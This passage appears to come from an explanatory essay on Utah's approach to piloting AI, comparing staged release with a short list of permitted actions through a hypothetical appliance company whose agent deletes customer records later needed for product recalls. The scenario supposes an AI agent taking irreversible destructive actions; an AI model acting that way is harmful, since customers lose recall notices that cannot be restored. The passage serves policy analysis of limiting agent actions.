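If a pilot reveals irreversible harm, pausing the AI can protect later patients but not the first victim. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is therefore less willing to test uses whose harms are severe or hard to undo. But to apply that rule, officials must first foresee what the harms might be.

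### Archiving instead of deleting

The appliance company could adopt either part of Utah's design. With staged release, its agent might delete 400 of the 40,000 records and wait three months for complaints. Unless one of the products needed a recall in that time, the company would find nothing wrong and delete the rest.

A short list of permitted actions would protect it better. If the agent could archive records but not delete them, the addresses would survive even if nobody had thought of recalls. But the company would pay for more storage, and the agent would be less useful. Utah's approach is hardest to apply to general-purpose agents, because companies buy them largely for work that nobody has listed in advance.

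A list can also contain actions that are more harmful than they look. If the nightly job copied addresses only from the main table, archiving the records would still keep the recall letters from going out. But once someone noticed, the company could restore the addresses and send the letters late.
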